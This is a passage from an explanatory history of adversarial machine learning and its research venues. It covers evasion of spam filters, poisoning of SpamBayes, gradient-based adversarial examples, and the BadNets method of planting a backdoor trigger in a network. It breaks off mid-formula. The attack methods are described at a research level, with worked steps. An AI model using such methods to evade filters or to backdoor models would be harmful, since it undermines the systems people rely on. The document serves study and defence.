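# Academic venues for adversarial machine learning and the security of machine learning systems

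## Attacks on machine learning and how research venues choose papers

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, such as spam filters, malware detectors, face recognition systems and chatbots, and of defences against those attacks. Computer security and machine learning researchers both work on the subject, but they publish in different places under different rules. In 2018 *SoK*, a review of the security and privacy of machine learning by Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, still found the work "fragmented across several research communities" with no common vocabulary. Since 2007 a small set of workshops and conferences has brought the two groups together. Their organisers and reviewers decided which attacks were interesting and what evidence a defence needed, and so had a say in who counted as an AI security researcher.

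### The main attacks

The names of the attacks have since settled. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, sorts them partly by when the attacker acts. In an evasion attack, the attacker acts after the model is trained, changing an input so that the model gets it wrong. Researchers call the changed input an adversarial example. For instance, black and white stickers on a road sign can make a vision system misread the sign.

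In a poisoning attack, which comes earlier, the attacker tampers with training data to change what the model learns. A spammer might send junk mail padded with long runs of ordinary words, so that a filter trained on it begins to block legitimate mail. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. To plant one in an image classifier, an attacker can add a small patch to some of the training pictures and change their labels to a class the attacker chooses. The finished model then puts any picture with the patch into that class. This attack involves both stages, since someone has to tamper with the training data and someone has to show the model the trigger later.

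Other attackers want information. Model extraction means recovering a model's design or parameters, or building a working copy, by querying it. For example, a rival could send many inputs to a paid prediction service and train a substitute on the answers. Membership inference means working out whether a given record was in the training data. If the data came from patients with a rare disease, confirming that someone's record was included reveals their diagnosis.

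### An evasion worked by hand

Spam filters make the easiest example. A linear filter gives every word a weight, adds up the weights of the words in a message, and blocks the message if the total is above a threshold. In a naive Bayes filter, a common kind, the weight of a word is

$$\ln \frac{P(\text{word} \mid \text{spam})}{P(\text{word} \mid \text{legitimate})},$$

so words more common in spam get positive weights and words more common in legitimate mail get negative ones. Take a filter with four words: "prize" has weight 3 (about twenty times as common in spam), "claim" has 2, "thanks" has −0.5 and "meeting" has −2. The threshold is 4.

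| Words in the message | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| claim, prize | 2 + 3 = 5 | blocked |
| claim, prize, thanks | 5 − 0.5 = 4.5 | blocked |
| claim, prize, meeting | 5 − 2 = 3 | delivered |

Adding the single word "meeting" gets the message through, and no smaller edit exists. Deleting "prize" would also work, but the message would lose its sales pitch. If the threshold were 2.5, "meeting" alone would fail and the spammer would need to add "thanks" as well. In general, an attacker who knows the weights can rank the possible changes by how much each lowers the score, then make them in that order until the score crosses the threshold.

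Filters with realistic vocabularies can be beaten the same way. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek (2005) trained two kinds of filter on 500,000 labelled Hotmail messages, with just under 290,000 features. An attacker who had no contact with the filter and guessed good words by comparing public text with public spam needed to add 150 words or fewer to get half of the blocked spam through, while an attacker who could send test messages needed 30. Adding random dictionary words backfired because so much spam already contained them. Lowd and Meek had set the filters strictly enough to block 10% of legitimate mail. When they briefly tried 5%, the filters were even easier to beat.

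The general form replaces words with numbers. Write $x$ for the input, $y$ for its correct label, $f$ for the model and $d$ for the change. The attacker looks for a $d$ such that

$$f(x+d) \neq y \quad \text{and} \quad \|d\|_p \le \varepsilon.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ (eps) is the attacker's budget, and the $\ell_p$ norm is the ruler that measures how much of it a change uses up:

$$\|d\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |d_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

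With $p=2$ this is ordinary straight-line distance. As $p$ grows without limit, it becomes the largest change to any single feature, written $\ell_\infty$. An $\ell_\infty$ bound of 8 on an image therefore lets every pixel value change by up to 8 brightness levels. By convention, $\ell_0$ counts how many features changed. The spammer's extra "meeting" has an $\ell_0$ size of 1.

The way the size of a change is measured matters a good deal. Under an $\ell_\infty$ bound, which lets every input change by up to $\varepsilon$, an attacker can lower a linear score by as much as $\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$, where the $w_i$ are the weights. The absolute values of the four weights above add up to 7.5, so if words could be fractionally present, shifting each by about 0.13 would close the gap of 1. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 numbers, and changes too faint to see in each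 one can add up to a large change in the score.

The bound is a rough proxy for whether a person would notice the change. Shifting an image sideways by one pixel can produce a large $d$ even though nobody would see a difference. The bound hardly fits malware, because the altered program still has to run.

### What the attacker knows

A threat model states what the attacker wants, knows and can do. *Wild Patterns*, a 2018 history of the field by Biggio and Roli, divides the attacker's knowledge into four parts: the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. A white-box attacker knows all four, and can read the weights off the filter, as in the example above, or calculate which small change to an input raises a neural network's error fastest. A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs. A grey-box attacker, who falls in between, typically knows the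 features and the type of algorithm, collects similar data, trains a substitute model, and tries attacks that worked on the substitute against the real target.

An attacker may need only black-box access to find words that get messages past a filter. In Lowd and Meek's procedure, the attacker takes one message that the filter delivers and one that it blocks, and changes the first into the second a word at a time, resubmitting it after each change until the filter blocks it. The attacker then adds dictionary words one at a time to this barely blocked message, and any word that gets it delivered is a good word. Lowd and Meek also proved in *Adversarial Learning* that, for linear filters in which each word is either present or absent, an attacker can use a polynomial number of queries to find an edit at most twice the size of the smallest one that works. The attacker starts from a delivered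 message, drops every unnecessary change, and replaces two changes with one wherever the filter allows it.

Even so, a black-box attacker always knows something about the target. Biggio and Roli give the example of a malware detector that watches programs run. Adding code that never executes won't fool this detector, so the attacker has to know at least what kind of evidence the detector uses.

Few real attackers have white-box access, but researchers assume it to test a system against the worst case, as Vassilev and colleagues explain. The usual measure is robust accuracy, the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack. A weak attack finds fewer errors, which makes the model look safer than it is. It is therefore important to test with adaptive attacks, which are designed after the defence is fixed and with knowledge of how it works.

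### How papers get in

Computer scientists publish mainly at annual conferences. Members of a conference's program committee, who are themselves researchers, review each submitted paper and recommend whether to accept it. At most large conferences, authors can reply to the reviews before the decision. Review is usually double-blind, meaning that authors and reviewers do not learn each other's names. This helps prevent collusion and harassment. In the 2026 round of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a malicious user extracted and released the identities of authors and reviewers for a large part of the submissions (ICLR, 2026). Reports of collusion attempts, threats and harassment followed immediately, and reviewers felt under pressure to change their scores.

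A workshop is a smaller meeting, often held for a single day alongside a conference. The organisers of the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) describe its workshops as an informal place for "work in progress and future directions". Outside researchers propose the topics, and the organisers choose among the proposals, weighing broader impact as well as scientific merit. A few people can therefore hold a meeting on a new subject long before a main conference has reviewers for it.

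Workshops also differ in whether they are archival. An archival venue formally publishes its papers in proceedings, and authors cannot then publish the same work elsewhere. USENIX, which runs one of the main security conferences, classes submitting the same work to several archival venues at once as "dishonesty or fraud". Non-archival workshops let authors publicize a strong result and still publish it elsewhere. For example, the NeuroAI Workshop at NeurIPS 2024 encouraged authors to send short versions of papers they had also submitted to the main conference.

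In explaining their rules for 2027, the chairs of ICLR say that one purpose of review is to help institutions allocate jobs, tenure, grants and computing power. They also write that judging a paper's significance is "entirely subjective", and that research communities are "defined by their collective taste in problems and solutions". About 20% of ICLR's 2026 submissions had no author on the program committee, and those that reached full review were accepted at about half the rate of papers that did have one. Weaker work probably explains much of the gap, and the chairs mention low-quality and AI-generated papers in this group. But some of the gap may come from these authors being less familiar with what ICLR reviewers like, and the acceptance rates alone can't separate the two causes.

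For 2027, the chairs allow new authors one submission each, and define new authors as people who have never published at a major conference in AI, machine learning, computer vision, robotics or language processing. Under this definition, a security researcher with ten papers at security conferences but none at these counts as a new author. The chairs concede that the policy may constrain some established interdisciplinary researchers.

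### Security conferences and machine learning conferences

The leading computer security conferences are the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P), USENIX Security, the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (CCS), and the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS). The leading machine learning conferences are NeurIPS, ICLR, and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML).

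The plainest difference between venues is whether a paper needs an attacker. In its guidance for 2027, USENIX Security asks for a threat model in every paper on the security of machine learning, covering the attackers, the parts of the system they can reach, and how general and practical the attack is. Papers on robustness must consider a malicious adversary. Robustness to noise alone is out of scope, and the chairs reject out-of-scope papers without review. The general criteria that NeurIPS gave its reviewers in 2026 were quality, clarity, significance and originality, with no mention of an attacker, so a paper on robustness to noise could do well there.

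Security reviewers also expect that a paper may affect someone's product. The 2027 call for the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy requires authors who find a vulnerability to disclose it by the rebuttal deadline, barring exceptional circumstances, and lets reviewers count a failure to do so against the paper. The NeurIPS (2026) code of ethics also asks for responsible disclosure, but typical machine learning papers involve no vendor to notify. They report a score on a shared benchmark, and NeurIPS runs a separate track for evaluations and datasets. For a defence against evasion, the score is usually robust accuracy on a standard set of images at a fixed $\varepsilon$. This makes defences easy to compare but does not show whether anyone would attack that way, which security reviewers tend to ask first.

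The two groups also handle reviews differently. ICLR makes the discussion of each paper public and keeps even rejected papers online with their authors' names. This helps researchers who want to break a rejected defence, because they can read why ICLR turned it down. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy keeps submissions confidential and bars a rejected paper from resubmission for a year. It publishes a short note with each accepted paper, giving the committee's reasons and remaining concerns.

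The communities still overlap. Nicolas Papernot, first author of the 2018 review, is a program chair of IEEE S&P for 2027, and the 265 papers that the NDSS Symposium accepted for 2026 include work on jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. But the 2027 *Call for Papers* for ACM ASIACCS, which is outside the leading four, discourages submissions that focus primarily on machine learning.

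Several venues fall between the two groups. AISec, the ACM Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security, is archival and meets alongside CCS. CAMLIS, the Conference on Applied Machine Learning in Information Security, draws many practitioners, who build, run or test security systems for an employer rather than mainly publish research. NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR have each hosted a changing series of workshops on robustness and security. IEEE SaTML, the Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning, is a full archival conference with its own program committee.

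## Spam filters, intrusion detection and the first joint workshops, 2004 to 2012

Spam filters and intrusion detection systems were the first learning systems to face determined attackers. Intrusion detection systems watch network traffic or running programs for signs of a break-in. Some learn which sequences of system calls (a program's requests to the operating system) are normal. In 2002, two groups found ways to evade these detectors by disguising known break-in programs so that they did the same damage through sequences that looked ordinary, as Barreno, Nelson and colleagues recount in *The security of machine learning* (2010).

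### Early attacks on spam filters

At the MIT Spam Conference in 2004, John Graham-Cumming of POPFile, a free spam filter, presented two attacks on POPFile itself. In the first, he added random words to a short spam message, and only 0.04% of the altered messages got through. In the second, he also put a web bug in each message, a remote image that lets the sender detect when someone opens it. He then trained a second filter to identify which added words were associated with delivery. After sending 10,000 messages to a single user, he had a small set of words that would get a spam message past the filter. Blocking remote images stops the attack, and Graham-Cumming called it impractical in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006). Wittel and Wu, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* (2004), had thought it might be worthwhile against a large group sharing one filter.

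Wittel and Wu also found that the same trick could work on one filter and fail on another. When they added 100 common English words to a spam message, 943 of 1,000 versions got past SpamBayes, a popular free filter, but CRM114 caught all of them. Critics objected that the test messages had very little header information, which real filters use heavily.

Graham-Cumming noticed that opinions on the danger of adding innocent words to spam seemed to depend on which kind of filter people sold. The makers of Bayesian filters said it had little effect, while two companies with other kinds of filter said it worked. He also distinguished attacks that get spam delivered from attacks that make a filter block legitimate mail. Henry Stern, Justin Mason and Michael Shepherd had tried the second kind in a 2004 technical report, adding common English words to the spam used for training and testing. The filter's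 precision, the share of blocked messages that were spam, fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another.

### The Berkeley taxonomy

In March 2006, a month after Graham-Cumming's article, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, made the same distinction and added two more. In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) asked whether an attacker could get a learning system to let a particular attack through, or could degrade it until its administrators switched it off. They used an intrusion detector as their running example and presented the work at ASIACCS, the security conference that now discourages papers focused mainly on machine learning.

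The taxonomy sorts attacks along three axes:

- **Influence** is what the attacker can touch. A causative attack changes the training data. An exploratory attack leaves training alone and works on the finished model, for instance by sending it test inputs.
- **Security violation** is the kind of harm. An integrity attack gets something harmful accepted. An availability attack causes so many errors, usually by getting legitimate inputs rejected, that the system becomes useless.
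- **Specificity** is how particular the attacker is. A targeted attack aims at one input or a few, and an indiscriminate attack at any of a broad class.

Causative attacks are what researchers now call poisoning, and most of the exploratory attacks are evasion. Two choices on each axis give eight classes, though specificity is really a matter of degree. The 2010 paper illustrated all eight with email:

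| | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Causative, targeted | Train the filter to pass one planned spam | Train it to block one legitimate message |
| Causative, indiscriminate | Train it to pass any one of several spams | Train it to block legitimate mail in general |
| Exploratory, targeted | Disguise one chosen spam | Flood one person's inbox with replies |
| Exploratory, indiscriminate | Disguise whichever spam will get through | Flood any of several inboxes |

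In an example of the top left cell, a spammer who plans to send "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" first sends harmless messages reading "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" Both messages contain the same words, so a filter that only counts words will let the sales pitch through if it has learned that the harmless messages are legitimate. An attacker causes the floods in the right-hand column by forging the victim's address as the sender of a spam campaign, which brings the victim bounced mail and angry replies. This has little to do with learning, and Barreno and colleagues found few exploratory availability attacks on learning components in the literature. They suspected that an attacker who wants to shut down a service and can't influence its training has easier ways to do it.

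The group also wrote the taxonomy as a game. The defender moves first and picks a learning procedure $H$. The attacker then picks a way of tampering with the training data $X$ and a way of choosing the inputs $E$ that the finished model $f = H(X)$ will face. The attacker wants to make the defender's total cost as large as possible:

$$\sum_{(x,y)\in E} C(x, f(x), y).$$

Here $C$ is the cost of giving input $x$ the label $f(x)$ when the correct label is $y$. In an exploratory attack, the attacker cannot alter $X$. An integrity attack assigns the higher cost to missed spam, and a targeted attack concentrates the cost on a few inputs. The defender commits first and the attacker generally knows the learning algorithm, so the game already has the basic structure of an adaptive attack.

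Learning theorists already had a result on the causative side. In 1993 Michael Kearns and Ming Li studied an attacker who controls a fraction $\beta$ of the training examples. They proved that such an attacker can in general stop a learner from reaching an error rate of $\varepsilon$ whenever

$$\beta \ge \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}.$$

In the worst case, an attacker who controls just under 1% of the training examples can prevent a filter from achieving an error rate of 1% or less. This bound left open whether anyone could do comparable damage to a real filter with ordinary emails.

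### Poisoning SpamBayes

In 2008 the Berkeley group presented an attack on SpamBayes, a spam filter with more than 700,000 downloads. Spammers were already disguising their messages, so the group chose a less studied method, the causative availability attack, which corrupts a filter's training data so that it blocks legitimate mail. If the filter blocks enough legitimate mail, its user will turn it off and see the spam.

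In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues assumed that the attacker could write the body of an email but not its headers, and that the victim would correctly label every attack email as spam before training on it. SpamBayes gives each word $w$ a raw score between 0 (legitimate) and 1 (spam):

$$\text{score}(w) = \frac{s_w}{s_w + h_w}.$$

Here $s_w$ is the fraction of spam in the training data that contains the word, and $h_w$ is the same fraction for legitimate mail. The filter smooths these scores and combines the most informative ones into a score for the message, then labels the message legitimate, unsure or spam.

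Take a mailbox with 5,000 messages of each kind, and a colleague's surname that appears in 20 legitimate messages and no spam. Its raw score is 0. If 101 attack emails containing the surname join the training data as spam, the score becomes

$$\frac{101/5101}{101/5101 + 20/5000} \approx 0.83.$$

The spam score of a common word that was in 2,000 legitimate messages and 500 spams only rises from 0.20 to 0.23. The attacker can't know which rare words the victim's mail will contain, but can include all of them, because adding one word to an attack email does not weaken the email's effect on the scores of the others. Nelson and colleagues called this the dictionary attack.

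They tested it on a public collection of 92,189 emails, mostly built from the mail of the energy company Enron. With a training set of 10,000 messages and attack emails listing 90,000 words common on Usenet, an internet discussion system, control of 1% of the training messages made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. The 2010 paper repeated the attack with smaller training sets of about 1,000 messages, again with 1% of them under the attacker's control:

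| Words in the attack emails | Legitimate mail labelled legitimate | Unsure | Spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 97% | 2.5% | 0.0% |
| An English dictionary | 66% | 23% | 12% |
| Common Usenet words | 47% | 29% | 24% |
| Every possible word | 4.6% | 12% | 83% |

The Usenet list did more damage than the dictionary because it included slang and misspellings. The last row is an idealized attack that no one could carry out. The realistic attacks were less stealthy than "1%" suggests because the emails were enormous. When they made up 2% of the messages, the Usenet attack emails contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail.

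In a second attack, called the focused attack, the attacker tries to block one particular message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract, by sending emails containing words he expects to be in it. Nelson and colleagues tested this on 20 target messages, sending 300 attack emails to a mailbox of 5,000 messages for each target. When the attacker guessed 30% of the target's words, its label changed in 60% of cases.

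The group's main defence, Reject On Negative Impact, trains the filter with and without each new message, compares the two versions on a set of messages with known labels, and discards the new message if it makes the results significantly worse. In the 2010 tests it caught every dictionary attack email, but it also discarded about 3% of harmless messages and made training about a hundred times slower. It was weak against focused attacks, removing only 25% of the attack emails even when they contained every word of the target, because damage to one future message hardly affects the results of a general test. Both attacks predated the defence, and the group did not design poison to evade it, so its perfect score on dictionary attacks is little evidence of how it would perform against an attacker who knew about it.

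### The NIPS workshop and its special issue

The Berkeley group published its first papers at security venues. Machine learning researchers came to the subject by using learning to catch attackers. In 2006 Philip Chan of the Florida Institute of Technology and Richard Lippmann of MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a defence research centre, edited a group of papers for the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. Of 19 submissions, they accepted two on spam, one on malicious programs and one on encrypted network traffic. One of the spam papers used text recognition to read words hidden in images, and spammers had already responded by distorting the images. In their introduction, *Machine Learning for Computer Security*, Chan and Lippmann (2006) concluded that a lasting advantage was hard to get, and called for research on classifiers that keep working while someone tries to subvert them.

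Lippmann and Pavel Laskov, of the German research institute Fraunhofer FIRST, took this up in a 2007 workshop at NIPS (now NeurIPS), *Machine Learning in Adversarial Environments for Computer Security*. According to its abstract, the workshop aimed to find problems and solutions common to different security applications, and to determine whether learning could work well against an adversary. The organisers also wanted to start a conversation between security and machine learning researchers, and to draw the NIPS community's attention to security problems.

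About a month later, Laskov's call for papers (2008) invited participants to submit full papers to a special issue of the journal *Machine Learning*. He wrote that earlier work had mostly been attacks on particular applications and algorithms that were robust in certain scenarios. He asked for theory that would hold across applications and show how much effort an attacker needs to evade or subvert a system, and how much accuracy a defender gives up for robustness. Final decisions were due by August 2008, but the issue came out in 2010. The Berkeley group published the full account of its taxonomy, the most complete classification of attacks on learning, in that issue, four years after the first version had appeared at a security conference.

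### AISec

The ACM Workshop on Security and Artificial Intelligence (AISec) gave the subject a regular place to publish, which a workshop at NIPS had not. It first met on 27 October 2008 in Alexandria, Virginia, alongside the CCS security conference, and Dirk Balfanz and Jessica Staddon edited its proceedings. In the foreword to the second year's proceedings, *AISec '09* (2009), the organisers gave the mission as "to stimulate increased collaboration between the Security and AI communities". They believed such collaboration was the best way to gain the security and privacy benefits of the information now available everywhere.

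The first AISec received 20 submissions and accepted nine. The bibliography entry in dblp, *1st AISecCCS 2008* (2008), lists seven research papers and two position papers. One research paper generalized the CAPTCHA, a puzzle used to distinguish people from programs, and another described software that learns a user's security and privacy policies under the user's control. The rest covered reputation systems, flooding attacks on networks, malware, worms, and feature selection for detecting anomalies. Nearly all of this work used machine learning or another kind of AI as a tool for security.

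The exception was a position paper, *Open problems in the security of learning*, by Barreno, Bartlett and colleagues (2008). They proposed looking for mathematical bounds on how far an adversary can influence a learner, and measuring how much each piece of information or control is worth to an attacker. Peter Bartlett was a learning theorist.

The balance was similar in 2009, when AISec accepted ten of 24 submissions. Several were about privacy on social networks, and one position paper proposed a framework for measuring how secure a learning method is. In 2010 AISec accepted ten of 15. The workshop was not very selective, so a researcher with an unusual paper on attacking a learning system had a good chance of publishing it in the archival proceedings of a meeting that security researchers already attended.

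### How the field got its name

Doug Tygar of Berkeley gave an invited talk at the 2010 AISec workshop, and the next year he and four colleagues published an expanded version there as *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011). The paper gave the field a name and defined it as "the study of effective machine learning techniques against an adversarial opponent". This included both designing algorithms that resist attack and studying what attackers can and can't do.

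They mainly argued that attackers can exploit the assumptions a learning algorithm makes. SpamBayes treats words as independent and scores each one using only the messages that contain it, so a few attack emails can sharply change the score of a rare word. Most words are rare, and an ordinary email is likely to contain several rare words.

A second case was a detector for abnormal traffic on Abilene, an American research network. It was based on the assumption that normal traffic varies in only a few regular ways, which it relearned every week. An attacker who planned to flood the network later could first send junk traffic along the same route, so that the detector would treat large swings there as normal. Raising average traffic on the affected links by 10% increased the chance that the later flood would go undetected from 3.67% to 28%. In a slower version, the Boiling Frog attack, the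 attacker added a little more junk each week so that no single week looked suspicious.

Huang and colleagues also advised designers choosing a threat model to assume that the attacker knows the learning algorithm. This follows Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography that a system's security should not depend on unrealistic secrets. But they warned that assuming the attacker also knows all the features and data may make the analysis too pessimistic. They asked researchers to work out what an attacker could realistically know and change in each application. An outside spammer, for example, can write whole new messages but can't alter other people's. The paper also added a third security violation, privacy, in which attackers use a model's responses to learn confidential information.

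The name "adversarial machine learning" predates the 2011 paper. The abstract of the NIPS workshop used the phrase "adversarial machine learning problems", and Lowd and Meek called their 2005 paper *Adversarial Learning*. The Berkeley group had mostly written about "secure learning" or "the security of machine learning". The 2011 paper used "adversarial machine learning" in its title and gave a definition and a taxonomy. NIST's 2025 taxonomy has the same title, though the 2011 paper was probably only one reason the name lasted.

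The AISec 2011 proceedings also contained *Understanding the risk factors of learning in adversarial environments*, by Nelson, Biggio and Laskov (2011). The same three published *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012) at ICML. It extended poisoning research, which had mainly covered simple anomaly detectors, to one of the standard classifiers of the time. They assumed an attacker who knows the training data, and conceded that this was generally unrealistic but gave a worst-case analysis.

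### The Dagstuhl workshop and who took part

In September 2012, Laskov, Tygar, Anthony Joseph of Berkeley and Fabio Roli of the University of Cagliari brought 29 researchers to Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings. According to Dagstuhl's *Machine Learning Methods for Computer Security* (2012), participants worried throughout the week that people in security were uneasy about machine learning and reluctant to use it. They wanted methods whose decisions a human operator could understand and correct, a proper definition of security for learning systems, and benchmarks to test it.

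In the manifesto that followed, Joseph, Laskov and colleagues (2013) gave priority to formal methods with provable guarantees, on which there had been little research. They also listed applications outside traditional security where attacks might matter, including plagiarism detection, sentiment analysis and computer vision, "particularly in the context of biometrics". Image classifiers soon became the field's main subject, and researchers later argued over who had discovered adversarial examples. Provable guarantees were harder to achieve, and after another Dagstuhl seminar on the subject in 2022, Biggio, Carlini and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Security of Machine Learning* that there was still no comprehensive theory.

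Most people in the small field were security researchers who used learning. Ten of the 29 participants at Dagstuhl came from the universities of Cagliari, Berkeley and Tübingen, where Laskov then worked. Only four came from companies or a government agency. Governments were more visible as funders and reviewers. The US Air Force sponsored Lippmann's editorial work on both journal collections, and the reviewers for the 2006 one included staff of the National Security Agency and the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. Bartlett was one of a few learning theorists who took part. Another small group, including Tobias Scheffer and Michael Brückner, who were both at Dagstuhl, used game theory to study the contest between filter and spammer.

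The people who built spam filters were less prominent in this literature. In 2008 Nelson and colleagues cited two programmers, Paul Graham and Gary Robinson, for the ideas behind SpamBayes. They did not cite Graham-Cumming's talk or the report in which Stern, Mason and Shepherd had used common English words to spoil a filter's training four years earlier. The Berkeley paper described a more damaging attack and analyzed it much further, but the basic idea was already in the report. That April, Mason (2008) forwarded the Berkeley paper to the SpamBayes mailing list, in case people there hadn't seen it.

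## Deep learning and the security workshops at machine learning conferences, 2013 to 2022

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) made attacks on learning systems a popular subject, although it was not about security. Szegedy and colleagues were trying to understand deep neural networks, which pass an input through many layers of simple units and had recently become the best image classifiers. They looked for the smallest change to a picture that would make a network give it a different label. According to Biggio and Roli, they expected to have to alter the background or the shape of the object, but the changes were almost invisible.

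For a picture $x$ with $m$ pixel values between 0 and 1, and a wrong label $l$, they wanted the change $r$ that solves

$$\min \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l \quad \text{and} \quad x+r \in [0,1]^m.$$

An exact solution is hard to find for a large network, so they minimized a weighted sum of the size of $r$ and the network's error on label $l$, and adjusted the weight until they found a small change that made the network assign label $l$. They used this method to make AlexNet, an image classifier, label a range of pictures as ostriches. The average change over 64 examples was 0.0065 per pixel, or less than two of the 256 brightness levels.

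When Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, a network still classified about half correctly, but it got every adversarial digit wrong. Some adversarial digits also fooled other networks. A larger network misclassified 6.6% of the digits made to fool a small one, and the small network misclassified 20.3% of those made to fool the larger one, while a greater amount of random noise caused no errors. Some adversarial digits even fooled networks trained on a separate set of digits.

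A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered an explanation and a much faster attack. Researchers had suspected that deep networks were vulnerable because they were so nonlinear. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the networks were too linear, so that many tiny changes added up as they do in a linear spam filter. Their attack, the fast gradient sign method, treats the network as if it were linear near the picture:

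$$d = \varepsilon \, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

Here $J$ is the error that training tries to reduce, and $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters. The gradient shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the error, and the attacker changes every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises it. This takes a single gradient calculation.

With $\varepsilon = 0.25$, one kind of network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits. Goodfellow and colleagues then trained a larger version on ordinary and adversarial digits, weighted equally, and the figure fell to 17.9%. This adversarial training also improved accuracy on ordinary digits, in one comparison cutting the error rate from 0.94% to 0.84%, so it appealed even to readers who did not care about attackers. But the 17.9% was measured with the same one-step attack used in training, so it was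 weak evidence of resistance to stronger attacks.

### Why a pixel bound suited the reviewers

Goodfellow and colleagues justified their bound on the change to each pixel by the precision of digital images. An image with 8 bits per pixel discards any detail smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a sensible classifier should not change its answer when every pixel changes by less than that. This argument involves no attacker, and it doesn't cover their own test on digits, where the bound was a quarter of the range. They defended that figure by arguing that the digits are almost purely black and white and that people can still read them.

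A fixed $\varepsilon$ also let machine learning reviewers judge papers by the kind of benchmark score they were used to, without knowing how malware works or what an attack costs. Authors needed only a public image dataset and a neural network, not malware samples or spam archives. The bound was simple enough to prove theorems about.

Interest in adversarial machine learning grew quickly. In *Machine Learning Security at ICLR 2017*, her report on the conference, the AI safety researcher Viktoriya Krakovna (2017) judged that attacks were still ahead of defences but that defences were starting to catch up. Adversarial images now worked even after being printed and photographed, and could disrupt systems that identify objects in street scenes. The following year, Biggio and Roli counted more than 150 papers on the subject posted online in two years.

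### Who discovered adversarial examples

Many of these papers dated the start of the field to 2014, when Szegedy and colleagues presented their work at ICLR. Biggio and Roli called this a misconception and said the field was "well-established before 2014". They pointed to the 2007 NIPS workshop and its special issue, the Dagstuhl meeting, and AISec, which had reached its tenth edition in 2017. They also cited the early work on spam. In 2004 Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues showed how to evade a linear filter with a few changes and retrained the filter on simulated attacks, much as Goodfellow and colleagues later did with images.

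In 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov built a detector for malicious PDF files, and found that their most aggressive evasion attack worked on only 0.025% of the files when they used a nonlinear classifier. They suspected that the nonlinearity protected the detector, but their attack was better suited to linear classifiers. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which Biggio, Corona and colleagues presented at a European machine learning conference that September and posted online in 2017, described an attack that used the nonlinear classifier's own gradient and easily evaded PDF detectors. Šrndić and Laskov coauthored that paper, and later used the attack to show that nonlinear detectors like theirs were vulnerable.

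The 2013 paper by Biggio and colleagues also included altered handwritten digits. For cases where the attacker could not see the target model, they attacked a substitute trained on similar data, and the altered inputs usually fooled the target too. The paper came out about three months before Szegedy and colleagues posted theirs.

The two groups had asked different questions. Szegedy and colleagues wanted the smallest change that would fool the network. Biggio and colleagues set a limit on the change and looked for the most confident mistake within it. In the later version that Biggio and Roli give for several classes, the attacker solves

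$$\max_{x'} \Big( \max_{l \neq k} f_l(x') - f_k(x') \Big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x,x') \le d_{\max},$$

where $k$ is the correct class and $f_l(x')$ is the classifier's score for class $l$. Biggio and Roli argued that this is the better test of security, because a real attacker has no reason to stop at the first change that barely works. Confident mistakes also carry over to other models more reliably. By fixing $\varepsilon$ and increasing the error, Goodfellow and colleagues had come closer to this approach than to Szegedy's.

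Biggio and Roli were right about the age of the field, and gradient attacks on neural networks predate the work of Szegedy and colleagues. But the deep learning work added important results by showing that the best image classifiers failed on altered photographs that looked unchanged, and that the same altered input could fool networks with different designs. Biggio and colleagues had tested such transfer only between models using the same algorithm. Biggio and Roli described the two groups' discoveries as parallel, but complained that newcomers kept rediscovering known techniques, such as attacking a substitute model or repeating small gradient steps.

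Researchers mostly kept citing the later paper. The theoretical paper *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still credits Szegedy and colleagues with first observing the phenomenon. The organisers of a 2023 ICLR workshop on backdoors posted a list of *Related Workshops* that goes back only to 2017 and omits both AISec and the 2007 NIPS workshop.

### NIPS 2017 and BadNets

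The NeurIPS workshop *Machine Learning and Computer Security* met in Long Beach, California, on 8 December 2017. Jacob Steinhardt, Nicolas Papernot, Bo Li, Chang Liu, Percy Liang and Dawn Song organised it. Goodfellow spoke on defending against adversarial examples, and the political scientist Allan Dafoe spoke on AI and international security. Other talks covered detecting intrusions in cloud services and security at the payments company Ant Financial. Zico Kolter and Eric Wong won the prize for best defence paper for training networks with a mathematical guarantee against small changes to their inputs. The main conference also hosted a contest between attacks and defences on images.

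The best attack paper, *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), was about backdoors. Training a large network is expensive, so many people pay someone else to do it or download a trained network. *BadNets* examined what a dishonest supplier could do. The customer tests the network on private data and accepts it if the accuracy is high enough, so the backdoor must not noticeably reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs.

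Gu and colleagues first tried this on handwritten digits, with a small pattern of bright pixels in the bottom right corner as the trigger. They took a random share $p$ of the training images, added the pattern to copies of them, and gave each copy the label of the next digit up. If $T$ adds the pattern and $t(y)$ is the false label, the training set became

$$D' = D \cup \{(T(x), t(y)) : (x,y) \in S\}, \quad |S| = p|D|,$$

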